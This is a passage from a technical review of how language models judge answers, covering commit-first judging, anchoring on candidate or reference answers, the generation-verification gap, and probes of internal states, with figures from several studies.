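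In the commit-first runs, the judge solved each task once, before any scoring, and compared every program with that solution. Its accuracy *a* on a task was therefore either 1 or 0 for the whole run. On the interval task, the judge's solution was correct, so the bound allowed no false acceptances, and none occurred. On the duration task, its solution wrongly accepted malformed text. The bound was then 1, which offers no protection. Programs with the same mistake could match the judge's solution because commit-first judging, as Gozel writes, "moves the anchor from the candidate to the judge's own answer".

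In one duration run, the programs ended with an average score of 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same score as the judge's solution. Gozel takes this as a sign that the search had converged on the judge's mistake. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the task had only three hidden tests, so a program could score only 0, 0.333, 0.667 or 1. The other run ended at 0.958, above the judge's score.

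Gozel proposes a low-effort check before anyone adopts the procedure, which is to have the judge solve the tasks several times and score its solutions on hidden tests. Opus 4.8 never solved the duration task in three attempts, and commit-first judging failed there. It solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, yet commit-first judging worked in both runs. If one attempt in three succeeds, the chance of two successes in a row is about one in nine, so the good result on intervals may be partly luck. A judge that commits once per task bases every verdict on a single attempt. Committing several times and comparing the solutions would reduce that risk.

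The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts. As a default judge, it gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs out of 96, so the more capable model was the worse judge on this task. The experiment shows that such reversals happen, but it had too few tasks (four) and runs to show how common they are. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, published the run records and hidden tests so that others can check the counts.

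Zhou also found that the effect depended on the judge's ability, using a different set of programming problems. Each judge picked one of 16 programs for each problem, and Zhou compared the share of picks the judge accepted with the share that passed the tests. When a judge with 8 billion parameters committed to its own solution first, the gap narrowed from 38 to 23 percentage points. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap widened from 59 to 64 points.

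### With the candidate in view

Zhou and Gozel use the same name for two procedures. Gozel's judge solved the task before there was a candidate answer to judge. In Zhou's version, the candidate is in the prompt from the start, but the judge has to write a line beginning "My answer" before it compares. Zhou argues that the candidate may stay in view because what matters is that the judge commits to an answer of its own. The low false acceptance rate supports this. The judge also committed to the right answer 97% of the time with the candidate in view, so the candidates can hardly have misled it often.

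Zhang and Shrestha got a different result when they tried the one-call version. They told reviewers to commit to an answer before using the proposed solution, and removed the instruction to retain a correct solution. They tested four of their review directions, with 500 questions in each. The reviewer was the stronger model in two of these directions and the weaker model in the other two.

| Prompt | Right answers kept, of the 421 that only the reviewer had |
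|---|---|
| Commit first, other model's solution in view | 231 (55%) |
| Ordinary review of the other model's solution | 256 (61%) |
| Ordinary review of the reviewer's own solution | 404 (96%) |

The reviewers lost these answers before the comparison, because they often committed to a different answer from the one they gave alone. This happened 479 times, and in 270 of those cases (56%) the committed answer was the other model's. When a reviewer did commit to a right answer and the other model was wrong, the reviewer's final answer stayed right on 143 of 144 questions.

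Some of those matches would occur without any influence, since a second attempt may correct a wrong answer and the other model may have the same correct answer. Running the commit-first prompt without a candidate would show how many matches arise this way. But half of the questions were multiple-choice with up to ten options, and the rest were mathematical problems with countless possible wrong answers, so a share of 56% is hard to explain by coincidence. Some influence is also to be expected, since telling the model to disregard the candidate doesn't remove it from the input.

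The procedure failed partly because reviewers did not follow it. In the two mathematical directions, they wrote a committed answer on only 211 and 310 of the 500 questions. In the two general-knowledge directions, where they did commit, the committed answer matched the solo answer only 64% and 66% of the time.

The difference in difficulty may explain much of the disagreement with Zhou. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of its problems, whereas Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers got between 57% and 81% right alone on the full sets of questions. If difficulty is the reason, the judge can safely see the candidate answer when it finds the question easy, which is when it least needs protection from the candidate's influence. Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers also read complete worked solutions, which offer more to copy than the short answers in Zhou's experiment. The measures also differ. Zhou counts accepted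 errors among all wrong candidates, while Zhang and Shrestha look only at questions the reviewer got right alone and the other model got wrong.

An early experiment suggested that it helps to have the model solve the problem in a separate call. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that wrong answers in the prompt misled GPT-4 on elementary problems it could solve when asked separately. On ten mathematical questions, each judged twice with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 judgements. Telling it to solve the problem first, in the same call, reduced this to 6, though it still tended to repeat errors from the answers it had read. When it solved the problem in a separate call and was then given its own answer as a reference, the count fell to 3. Both counts are clearly lower than 14, but with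 so few judgements, chance could easily account for the difference between 6 and 3.

Separate calls are also the only way to be sure that the model answers before it judges. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, points out that the order of the fields in a reasoning model's output doesn't reveal the order in which it decided. The model may have settled on a verdict in its reasoning trace before it writes "My answer". The second call also needs the candidate itself as well as any notes about it. In Singh's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 extracted evidence from two competing answers in one call, then chose between the answers in a second call that contained only that evidence. They agreed with human preferences 4 to 6 percentage points less often than when they did both in one call.

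Having the model commit to an answer in an earlier call is not enough if it can change that answer later. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, the models' first answers stayed in the conversation, yet the models still abandoned most of their correct answers when all their peers gave the same wrong one. Commit-first judging prevents this only if the committed answer determines the verdict, for example through a program that compares it with the candidate.

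### Both answers side by side

A rule that accepts only matching answers discards any information in the candidate when the two answers differ. A reviewer might do better if it could compare its solo answer with the other model's and choose. Zhang and Shrestha tested this with a third call, which labeled the two solutions Response A and Response B without identifying which model wrote each. They asked which was correct, allowed the answer "neither", and requested a complete solution. They tested 24 pairs of models on mathematics and general knowledge, and the table gives accuracy on the questions that exactly one model in a pair had answered correctly on its own.

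| | Stronger model decides | Weaker model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 56.4% | 70.8% |
| Both answers shown, decider's own first | 75.2% | 62.0% |
| Both answers shown, other model's first | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Stronger model's solo answer | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Statistical selector | 79.4% | 79.4% |

Seeing both answers helped the stronger model a great deal but made the weaker one worse. A reviewer that could see its own answer mostly returned to it, whether it was right or wrong. When only the reviewer's own answer was right, its final answer was right 77% to 79% of the time, up from 42% in ordinary review. When only the other model's answer was right, the reviewer's final answer was right 53% to 60% of the time, down from 86%.

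These figures also indicate how much of the change was better judgement. If a reviewer picked its own answer with a fixed probability, regardless of which answer was right, its two rates would add up to 100%. The actual rates add up to 128% in ordinary review and to between 132% and 137% when both answers are shown. So the reviewers chose slightly better, but the larger change was that they picked their own answers about 35 percentage points more often. That helps only when the reviewer is the stronger model, and even then the selector from the last section did better without a third call.

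### When the judge has a reference answer

A judge that receives the correct answer should only have to compare it with the candidate. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges do this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. They prompted the judge to grade by the reference, so a candidate that matched the false reference counted as correct. Each reference appeared once with a matching candidate and once with a candidate that gave the other answer. These are the results for science questions when the false reference was a random answer of the same type.

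| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with a false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B without a reasoning trace | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with a reasoning trace | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that relied only on its own knowledge would score 0% in the last column, since it would accept the true answer and reject the one that matched the reference. A judge that accepted only candidates that agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge would reject everything and score 50%. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B without a trace scored close to 50%. Lee and colleagues' breakdown fits this reading, because accuracy fell most on candidates that matched the false reference.

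To test whether the judge's own knowledge caused the drop in accuracy, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the reference. The drop almost disappeared. It was also small for facts that change quickly, where a model's beliefs are likely to be weaker. These judges could compare answers, but they also used an answer of their own without being asked to.

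Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help GPT-4o. On the science questions, it increased the drop from 49 to 66 percentage points when the false references were random, but reduced it from 22 to 18 when they were plausible. Lee and colleagues stress that larger models were not consistently better. In their results, however, models trained to reason before answering did much better, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. The problem may therefore be minor in current frontier models. Where it remains, the safest way to enforce the comparison is to have a program do it.

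This result is the reverse of anchoring, since the judges gave the supplied text too little weight instead of too much. The difference may depend on how easily a model changes its own answer. A model is less likely to abandon a well-known scientific fact than the result of a long calculation.

References also stop helping when a question has many good answers. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference answer raised a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong items, from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of that gain arose because a correct answer in that test repeats the reference. On summaries, a reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, although under one of two scoring methods the increase could have been due to chance. A judge's own answer has the same limitation when it serves as the reference. Two good summaries of a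 report can differ in almost every sentence, so a judge that writes its own and looks for a match will reject good summaries.

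## When the model checks an answer it could not have produced

If a model checks a suggested answer by working out its own and comparing the two, it can judge the suggestion only as well as it can solve the question. A model that judges answers well on questions it can't solve must be doing something else.

Suppose the task is to write 8,633 as a product of two whole numbers greater than 1, and someone suggests 83 × 101. One multiplication shows that the suggestion is wrong, because 83 × 101 = 8,383, but it doesn't give the right answer. Finding that takes a search. The simplest method is to divide 8,633 by each prime number in turn until one divides it exactly. The first that does is 89, the 24th prime, which gives 89 × 97.

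Suppose a model working alone finds the factors in only 5% of runs. If it judges a candidate by re-solving the problem, it will reject 83 × 101 nearly every time, so rejecting it is weak evidence of checking. A re-solver accepts the correct candidate, 89 × 97, in only about 5% of runs, because its own attempt usually fails, whereas a model that multiplies the two numbers accepts it almost always. If a model accepts correct candidates far more often than it finds them, and seldom accepts wrong ones, that is good evidence that it checks them.

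Whether a model "can't solve" a question depends on the methods it has learned. Fermat's method, which looks for a difference of two squares, factors 8,633 on the first try. The number equals 93² − 4², so its factors are 93 − 4 = 89 and 93 + 4 = 97. The method is quick here because the two factors are close together. An experimenter should therefore measure the model's accuracy without suggestions on the same questions used in the test.

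### The gap and the P versus NP analogy

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model recognises correct answers and how well it produces them. The two scores are hard to compare. A model that guesses factors is almost never right, but one that guesses verdicts on an even mix of candidates is right half the time. If 80% of the candidates are wrong, a model can score 80% by rejecting everything. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, correct for this by subtracting the score of the better constant verdict. If a share α of the candidates is wrong, the corrected score is

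verification accuracy − max(α, 1 − α).

People often explain the gap by analogy with P versus NP, an open question in computer science. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

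*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that checking is easier for a language model. Part of its justification is that most people believe P ≠ NP and that language models are aligned with most people, which is no evidence about how well a model checks anything. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues, more convincingly, that a model writing a long deduction must find a whole chain of coherent steps, while a model checking one only has to test whether each step follows. That is plausible, though a model has more chances to make a mistake when it has more steps to test.

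The analogy is loose because complexity theory describes how the work grows as inputs get larger, which doesn't apply to a single four-digit number. The theory also assumes a machine that checks without error. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) reject the analogy in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, based on the retrieval view described earlier.

A quick way to check finished answers does not guarantee a quick way to check single steps, even for a perfect machine. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this with circuits of logic gates. The task is to find input bits that make the circuit output 1. Anyone can check a complete set of bits by running it through the circuit. But checking whether the first few bits are a good start requires knowing whether any completion works, which is as hard as the original problem.

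The work needed to refute a wrong answer also depends on which wrong answer is suggested. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) measures this for puzzles in which a list of clues determines who lives in which house. For each false claim, a program finds the smallest set of clues that contradicts it. Within the same puzzle, a single clue may be enough to refute one claim, while refuting another requires combining several. A model could therefore catch one wrong suggestion and miss the next without any change in its ability.

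### Early results with GPT-4

*The Generative AI Paradox*, the best-known early work, argued nearly the opposite, that models compare better with people at producing answers than at judging them. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against crowd workers on 13 language datasets, both at writing a response and at picking the right one from several options. On 10 datasets, at least one model beat the people at writing but did worse than them at picking, and on 7, both models did. But a model can fit this pattern and still recognise right answers more often than it produces them. This would happen if it scored 85% at writing and 90% at picking while people scored 80% and 95%.

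Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on tasks where a program can check every answer. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, connected points must have different colours. The other tasks were Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, and "Mystery" Blocksworld, the same puzzle with its actions and objects renamed.

| Task | GPT-4 solves alone | Solves with self-critique | Accepts correct candidates | Rejects wrong candidates |
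|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 79% | 90% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 4% | 93% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 85% | 81% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 3% | 99% |

(The Blocksworld verdicts need some caution, because the published error counts imply an overall accuracy of 82% and the published accuracy is 72%.)

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 tended to reject any answer. It accepted 5 of 118 correct colourings and 25 of 382 wrong ones, so correct colourings were no more likely to pass. Its accuracy on colourings was 72%, while rejecting all of them would have scored 76%. Checking a colouring only requires looking at each connected pair once, yet GPT-4's criticisms often cited connections that did not exist.

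The Game of 24 row is very different, and it is the best early evidence that a model can check answers it can't produce. GPT-4 solved 5% of the puzzles but accepted 79% of correct expressions. Re-solving can't explain that, particularly since a puzzle can have several solutions and the model would have to find the suggested one. The two tests aren't quite comparable, because the solving test used 100 of the harder puzzles and the verification test drew on 1,000 of all levels. The 5% figure also understates GPT-4's ability, since it solved 42% of the hard puzzles at least once when given 25 attempts at each. But neither point comes close to explaining the gap between 5% and 79%.

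Self-critique lowered the score even here because so few first attempts were right. When only 5 of 100 are right, a judge with these error rates accepts about 4 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. A later section discusses this problem.

A computer can check all four kinds of answer quickly, so by analogy with P versus NP, GPT-4 should be able to check them all. It succeeded where the check used familiar arithmetic or familiar words. That supports Stechly and colleagues' point that computational complexity is a poor guide to what language models can do, but GPT-4's success on Game of 24 counts against their more general pessimism about verification.

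Planning has remained difficult for some newer models. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), four models mostly failed on plans of 2 to 30 actions, often by choosing actions the rules did not allow. They also rarely recognised impossible problems, although the prompt warned that there might be some.

### Checking steps of olympiad proofs

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the test to difficult mathematics. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent competition problems. Mathematicians graded 1,860 steps from 200 solutions, which took more than 500 hours. Most of the problems required an open-ended answer, such as a proof, so a verifier could not just compare final answers.

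Each of the three models then judged its own steps. On nearly every problem, the share of steps it judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly, and Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But a verifier that accepts every step agrees with the mathematicians on exactly the steps that are correct, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. Any verifier that discriminates even slightly, without rejecting too much, will beat the solve rate, so the useful measure is how far a model exceeds it.

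Across all three models' solutions, 1,080 steps were correct, so accepting everything scores 58.1%. The published acceptance and rejection rates give these margins for judging all the steps, not only a model's own:

| Verifier | Accepts correct steps | Rejects wrong steps | Right verdicts | Margin over accepting everything | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 87.8% | +29.7 points | 2.4 |
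| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% | 84.1% | +26.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 74.9% | +16.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 63.0% | +4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 13.2% | 54.6% | −3.5 | −0.1 |

GPT-5's margin is large, GPT-4.1's is small, and Qwen2.5-7B would have done better by accepting every answer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their performance levels are out of date, but the spread between them shows that "verification beats generation" can be true of both a good judge and a nearly useless one.

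The step scores also somewhat overstate how well the verifiers find errors. Mathematicians marked a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error, so a verifier that spots one mistake can get credit for rejecting every step that depends on it. When GPT-5 had to name the first wrong step, it succeeded on 63% of the faulty solutions.

For whole solutions, the trivial baseline switches to rejecting everything, which scores 79% because the published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. GPT-5 judged 92% of the solutions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 judged only 67% correctly, below the baseline, because it accepted 65 faulty solutions. It was too lenient, but it could still partly tell correct solutions from faulty ones, since it accepted 41 of the 42 correct solutions and rejected 59% of the faulty ones. When it had to solve problems itself, it wrote only 4 fully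 correct solutions out of 72.

The open model gpt-oss-120B improved considerably when it could write a longer reasoning trace before its verdicts, but taking a majority vote over many short judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B added almost nothing. This difference makes sense if a verifier has to follow the argument from one step to the next.

### When checkers fall back on solving

A model asked to check an answer may still solve the question. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models both generate and verify solutions to 2,347 mathematical problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers measured difficulty by the average success rate across models. Where possible, they showed the verifiers equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

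As problems got harder, verifiers accepted fewer correct solutions, but their rate of rejecting wrong ones showed no clear trend. A verifier that re-solves each problem would produce this pattern. On hard problems it makes more mistakes and so rejects more correct answers, but its mistakes seldom match the wrong candidate, so it still usually rejects that candidate.

The text the verifiers wrote supports this reading. They tended to write their own solution for comparison, and that solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues call faulty solutions a major cause of false rejections, which seems fair, though the other 61% need another explanation.

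Rejection rates also depended on which model had made the error, and pure re-solving doesn't explain this well. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. For a fair comparison, the researchers used only problems on which every generator had made at least one error. A verifier that simply re-solved each problem would accept 83% of Qwen3's wrong answers only if it kept making the same mistakes. Two Qwen models may well share some mistakes, but nearly all verifiers showed the same pattern. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, whereas strong ones tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason from it consistently. Verifiers seem to have accepted these wrong answers because the working was coherent.

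Verifiers that solved more problems also judged solutions better, but the strength of this relation depended on difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, the relation was nearly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematical problems, the average of the two rates (accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones) levelled off at around 65%, even for the best solvers. On hard questions in the other two areas, solving ability made little difference. Most of these models date from 2024 and did not write long reasoning traces, but in a smaller test with reasoning models, difficult problems and strong generators again made verification harder.

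### Recognising a fact

Facts are different because there is often nothing to work out. Davidson and colleagues compare the gap between producing and checking a fact to the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. To see when the gap appears, they invented 150 facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures the disease "Blue Striped Axzazari", and trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten sentences about each fact. During training, they asked each model to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

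All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could judge the facts with accuracy well above chance while naming almost no cures. With enough training, the gap usually closed. Further training on unrelated facts then reopened it, because the models lost the ability to produce the original facts much faster than the ability to recognise them.

The same pattern shows up in frontier models. When asked for the scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right one 50% of the time. When shown suggested scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. A model that only produced its own answer and compared it with the suggestion would have accepted only about half of the correct scores.

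When half the suggestions are wrong, GPT 5.4 judges 84% of suggestions correctly, 34 points better than accepting or rejecting them all. If only one in ten is wrong, its accuracy is about 81%, while accepting everything would score 90%. If its error rates for right and wrong suggestions stay the same, it beats both accepting everything and rejecting everything only when roughly 19% to 87% of the suggestions are wrong.

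A model can fail to produce an answer but accept it when suggested, without using two different abilities. Suppose a faint memory of a basketball game leads the model to give the right score a probability of 30% and one wrong score 35%. When asked for the score, it answers wrongly. But if someone suggests the right score, the model can sensibly accept it, because 30% is far more than a random basketball score would get. Both responses come from the same faint memory. The model hasn't checked the score independently, as it could check a suggested product by multiplying 83 by 101.

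A further experiment suggests that a model's acceptance of an answer can mean little. Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned an invented fact and trained them on a new answer to the same question. When asked the question, the models gave the new answer, but they accepted both answers as correct. Their training text had never said that the old answer was now wrong. Frontier models showed a milder version of this with weekly pop charts. They were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position in a neighbouring week. A test of factual verification should therefore include answers that used to be true, since a model can reject made-up answers just because it has never seen them.

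Letting the frontier models reason more did not close the gap. In OpenAI's models, it raised acceptance of both true and false statements, so it mainly changed their threshold for accepting a statement.

### Answers to unsolved questions

If models can judge answers they couldn't find, they might help with questions nobody has answered. Nie, Liu and colleagues (*UQ*, 2025) collected 500 such questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and built procedures in which models screen proposed answers before human experts see them. Because the unsolved questions have no answer key, the researchers first tested the procedures on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers.

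The motivation for the project was that OpenAI's o3 answered only 20% of the exam questions correctly, but 65% of its verdicts on other models' answers were right. That comparison alone is weak evidence that o3 can judge answers, because most answers to such questions are wrong, and a model that rejected every one would usually be right.

The published rates imply that only 65 of the 500 answers with detailed results were correct, so rejecting every answer would score 87%.

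| Procedure | Correct answers accepted (of 65) | Wrong answers accepted (of 435) | Right verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 87% | 0 |
| Ask o3 once | 51 | about 195 | 58% | 0.9 |
| Best pipeline, two models | 16 | 24 | 85% | 0.9 |

The pipeline has o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each examine an answer in three stages, judging it repeatedly at every stage. It accepts the answer only if all the judgements agree. This raised accuracy from 58% to 85%, but d′ stayed about the same, so most of the gain seems to come from a stricter threshold. With only 65 correct answers, a modest improvement in discrimination could have gone unnoticed.

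Even so, the pipeline was useful as a filter. An answer that passed had a 40% chance of being right, compared with 13% for an answer picked at random. Using the filter saves experts a lot of reading but discards three-quarters of the correct answers.

For the unsolved questions, Nie and colleagues used a version of the screening with o3 alone. On the exam, 31% of the answers this version passed were right. On the unsolved questions, it passed 144 answers. Human reviewers were able to check 91 of them and judged ten correct. The models often cited references that did not exist, and the screening missed this.

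### Training one skill and testing the other

If checking and solving are one ability, training a model in either should improve both. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, 2026) tested this on three small Qwen2.5 models. They trained one copy of each to solve math problems, rewarding it for right answers. They trained another copy only to judge its own solutions, half of them right and half wrong, and never rewarded it for solving problems. They then tested both copies on solving six sets of problems and on judging another model's solutions.

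| Model size (parameters) | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to verify | Verifying: untrained | Verifying: trained to solve | Verifying: trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained to verify answers solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. Learning to solve did not make the two smaller models better at verifying, and it made the 3-billion-parameter model worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that training transfers from verifying to solving, but not from solving to verifying.

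The largest model doesn't fit that conclusion well. Learning to solve improved its verification by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training in verification, so the asymmetry may be a feature of very small models. For the smallest model, being "as good as training in solving" also means little, because that training made almost no difference on four of the problem sets. With a majority vote over many answers, the untrained model and the copy trained to solve both averaged about 23% on those sets, and the copy trained to verify averaged 25%.

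It is also unclear what the verifying copies learned. A model that judges a solution can write a reasoning trace first, and Zhou and colleagues found that such traces often contain a fresh solution. Rewarding correct verdicts may therefore indirectly reward good solving, which would explain the one-way transfer even if checking did not improve. But Chen and colleagues gave both copies of the 7-billion-parameter model partly written solutions with mistakes inserted, and the copy trained to verify recovered more often than the copy trained to solve, even though the two were about equally good at solving from scratch. The verifying copy also used about a quarter as many tokens on ordinary problems. So it probably learned something about noticing errors. Solving and checking look more like two skills with many shared parts than like a single ability or two separate ones.

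### How far checking depends on solving

Models that are better at solving problems are usually better at verifying answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which tested 21 models on nine tasks, including sudoku and logic problems. But when strong solvers judged their own solutions or those of related models, they accepted more of the wrong ones than weaker solvers did, presumably because they would make the same errors themselves and so the answers looked right to them.

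The newer reasoning models also gained very little from checking their own work. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older model families. These phrases don't prove that the models checked anything, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, a reasoning model's solo accuracy already reflects some of its ability to verify, so a small gain from checking doesn't mean that the model checks badly.

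Models can also rank differently as solvers than as verifiers. In Nie and colleagues' tests, o3 answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but judged answers better when each model received a single prompt.

A model's ability to judge an answer depends even less on its ability to produce one when it has a reference solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that a judge with a reference solution need not be a strong model to mark olympiad proofs as pass or fail, but that strength matters more without one. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes trying three smaller or cheaper models as proof checkers and abandoning them because they were inaccurate or favoured certain models' proofs.

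A model's ability to check an answer seems to depend less on whether it can solve the whole question than on whether it can do the steps the check requires. To reject 83 × 101 as a factorization, a model must multiply reliably, but it doesn't have to know how to search for factors. GPT-4 could do the arithmetic in Game of 24, so it could judge answers that it rarely found itself. It could not keep track of the connections in a small graph, and there it failed at both finding and judging answers. When a question offers no such check, or the model doesn't use it, the model must rely on its own attempt or on how convincing the suggested answer looks. Its verdicts are then least reliable on hard questions with well-argued wrong answers.

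## What probes of internal states can show

When a model rejects 418, its output often doesn't show whether it tested the number or only reacted to how the number looked. Researchers can look for the difference in its internal states, usually with a probe. Probes can also reveal cases where a model accepts a wrong suggestion even though its internal states distinguish that suggestion from a right one.

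### How a probe works

To build a probe for "this candidate is wrong", an experimenter shows the model hundreds of questions with candidates, some right and some wrong. Each time, the experimenter records the internal state at the same layer and the same token, such as the last token of the prompt. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, this state consists of 5,376 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

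score = w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>h<sub>n</sub> + b,

where h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>n</sub> are the numbers in the state. Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until wrong candidates tend to score higher than right ones. The model itself stays the same. Most researchers choose such a simple classifier on purpose. A more powerful one might take the question and the candidate from the state and do the arithmetic itself, so its success would be weak evidence about the model.

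A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples by chance, so the experimenter tests it on examples left out of training. The usual measure is again the AUC. A value of 0.96 means the wrong candidate scores higher than the right one in 96 of 100 random pairs, compared with 50 for guessing. An AUC near 0 is also informative, because it means the probe ranks almost every pair in reverse.

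A probe can read a property from a model's internal state even if that property plays no part in the model's answer. For instance, a probe might detect that 418 is even, even if the model never uses that fact. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) could predict a model's verdict from its states at several tokens, but altering the states at some of these tokens made no difference to the verdict.

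### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The test had 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones, which were valid conclusions with a single change, such as a negation or two swapped names. The model answered YES all 1,200 times. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions, and changing the order of the options made no difference.

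The researchers then trained a probe on the states at the answer token. The answer was always YES, so the probe could not classify the conclusions by the token alone. The conclusions came from 30 logical structures, each filled in with 20 different subjects, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, because picking the layer with the best test result would have inflated the AUC. The probe's AUC was 0.964 overall and at least 0.90 on every structure, and it classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly. Based on a comparison with shuffled labels, the probability of doing this well by chance was at most one in a thousand.

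Much of this information also reached the model's output. The margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, without any probe or training. But the margin was positive in all 1,200 trials and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. With greedy decoding, any positive margin produces a YES, so a valid conclusion with a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one with a margin of 2.4 both get a YES.

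Villuri and colleagues therefore moved the cut-off to about 2.93, a single number they fitted and again tested on structures left out of the fitting. With this cut-off, an answer counts as YES only if the model gives YES at least 19 times the probability of NO. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the cut-off worked equally well, but only because the researchers knew that half of the conclusions were valid. A cut-off fitted to one wording of the question worked less well on some others.

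Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin fell almost to zero and accuracy rose to 82%, while the AUC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could reach that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added computation as well as moving the threshold.

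### Judging the candidate or sensing that it looks odd

A probe can reach a high AUC even if the model never compares the conclusion with the premises. In the main test, 527 of the 600 invalid conclusions reversed a statement, for example by adding "not". If valid conclusions in this collection are mostly affirmative, the word "not" is itself evidence that a conclusion is invalid.

To measure this effect, Villuri and colleagues also trained probes on the same conclusions with the premises missing or wrong.

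| Input to the model | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|
| Conclusion with its own premises | 0.962 |
| Conclusion with another problem's premises | 0.828 |
| Conclusion alone | 0.817 |

A conclusion is neither valid nor invalid without its premises, so the probe's score of 0.817 without them must come from the conclusion's wording and plausibility. Removing the premises also makes the prompt shorter and less natural, which could change the model's internal states in other ways. Swapping in another problem's premises avoids this and gave much the same result. The increase to 0.962 therefore depends on having the right premises. But the probe achieved well over half of its advantage over chance without them, so the headline figure of 0.964 overstates the evidence that the model judged the conclusions.

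The premises mattered more for some types of error than for others. On plain negations, the conclusion alone gave an AUC of 0.933. Other invalid conclusions swapped roles, as when "the manager paid the auditor" becomes "the auditor paid the manager". Both versions use the same words and are about equally plausible, and the conclusion alone gave an AUC of only 0.592, compared with 0.915 with the premises. This is good evidence that the states reflect the relation between the conclusion and its premises, though there were only 46 role swaps.

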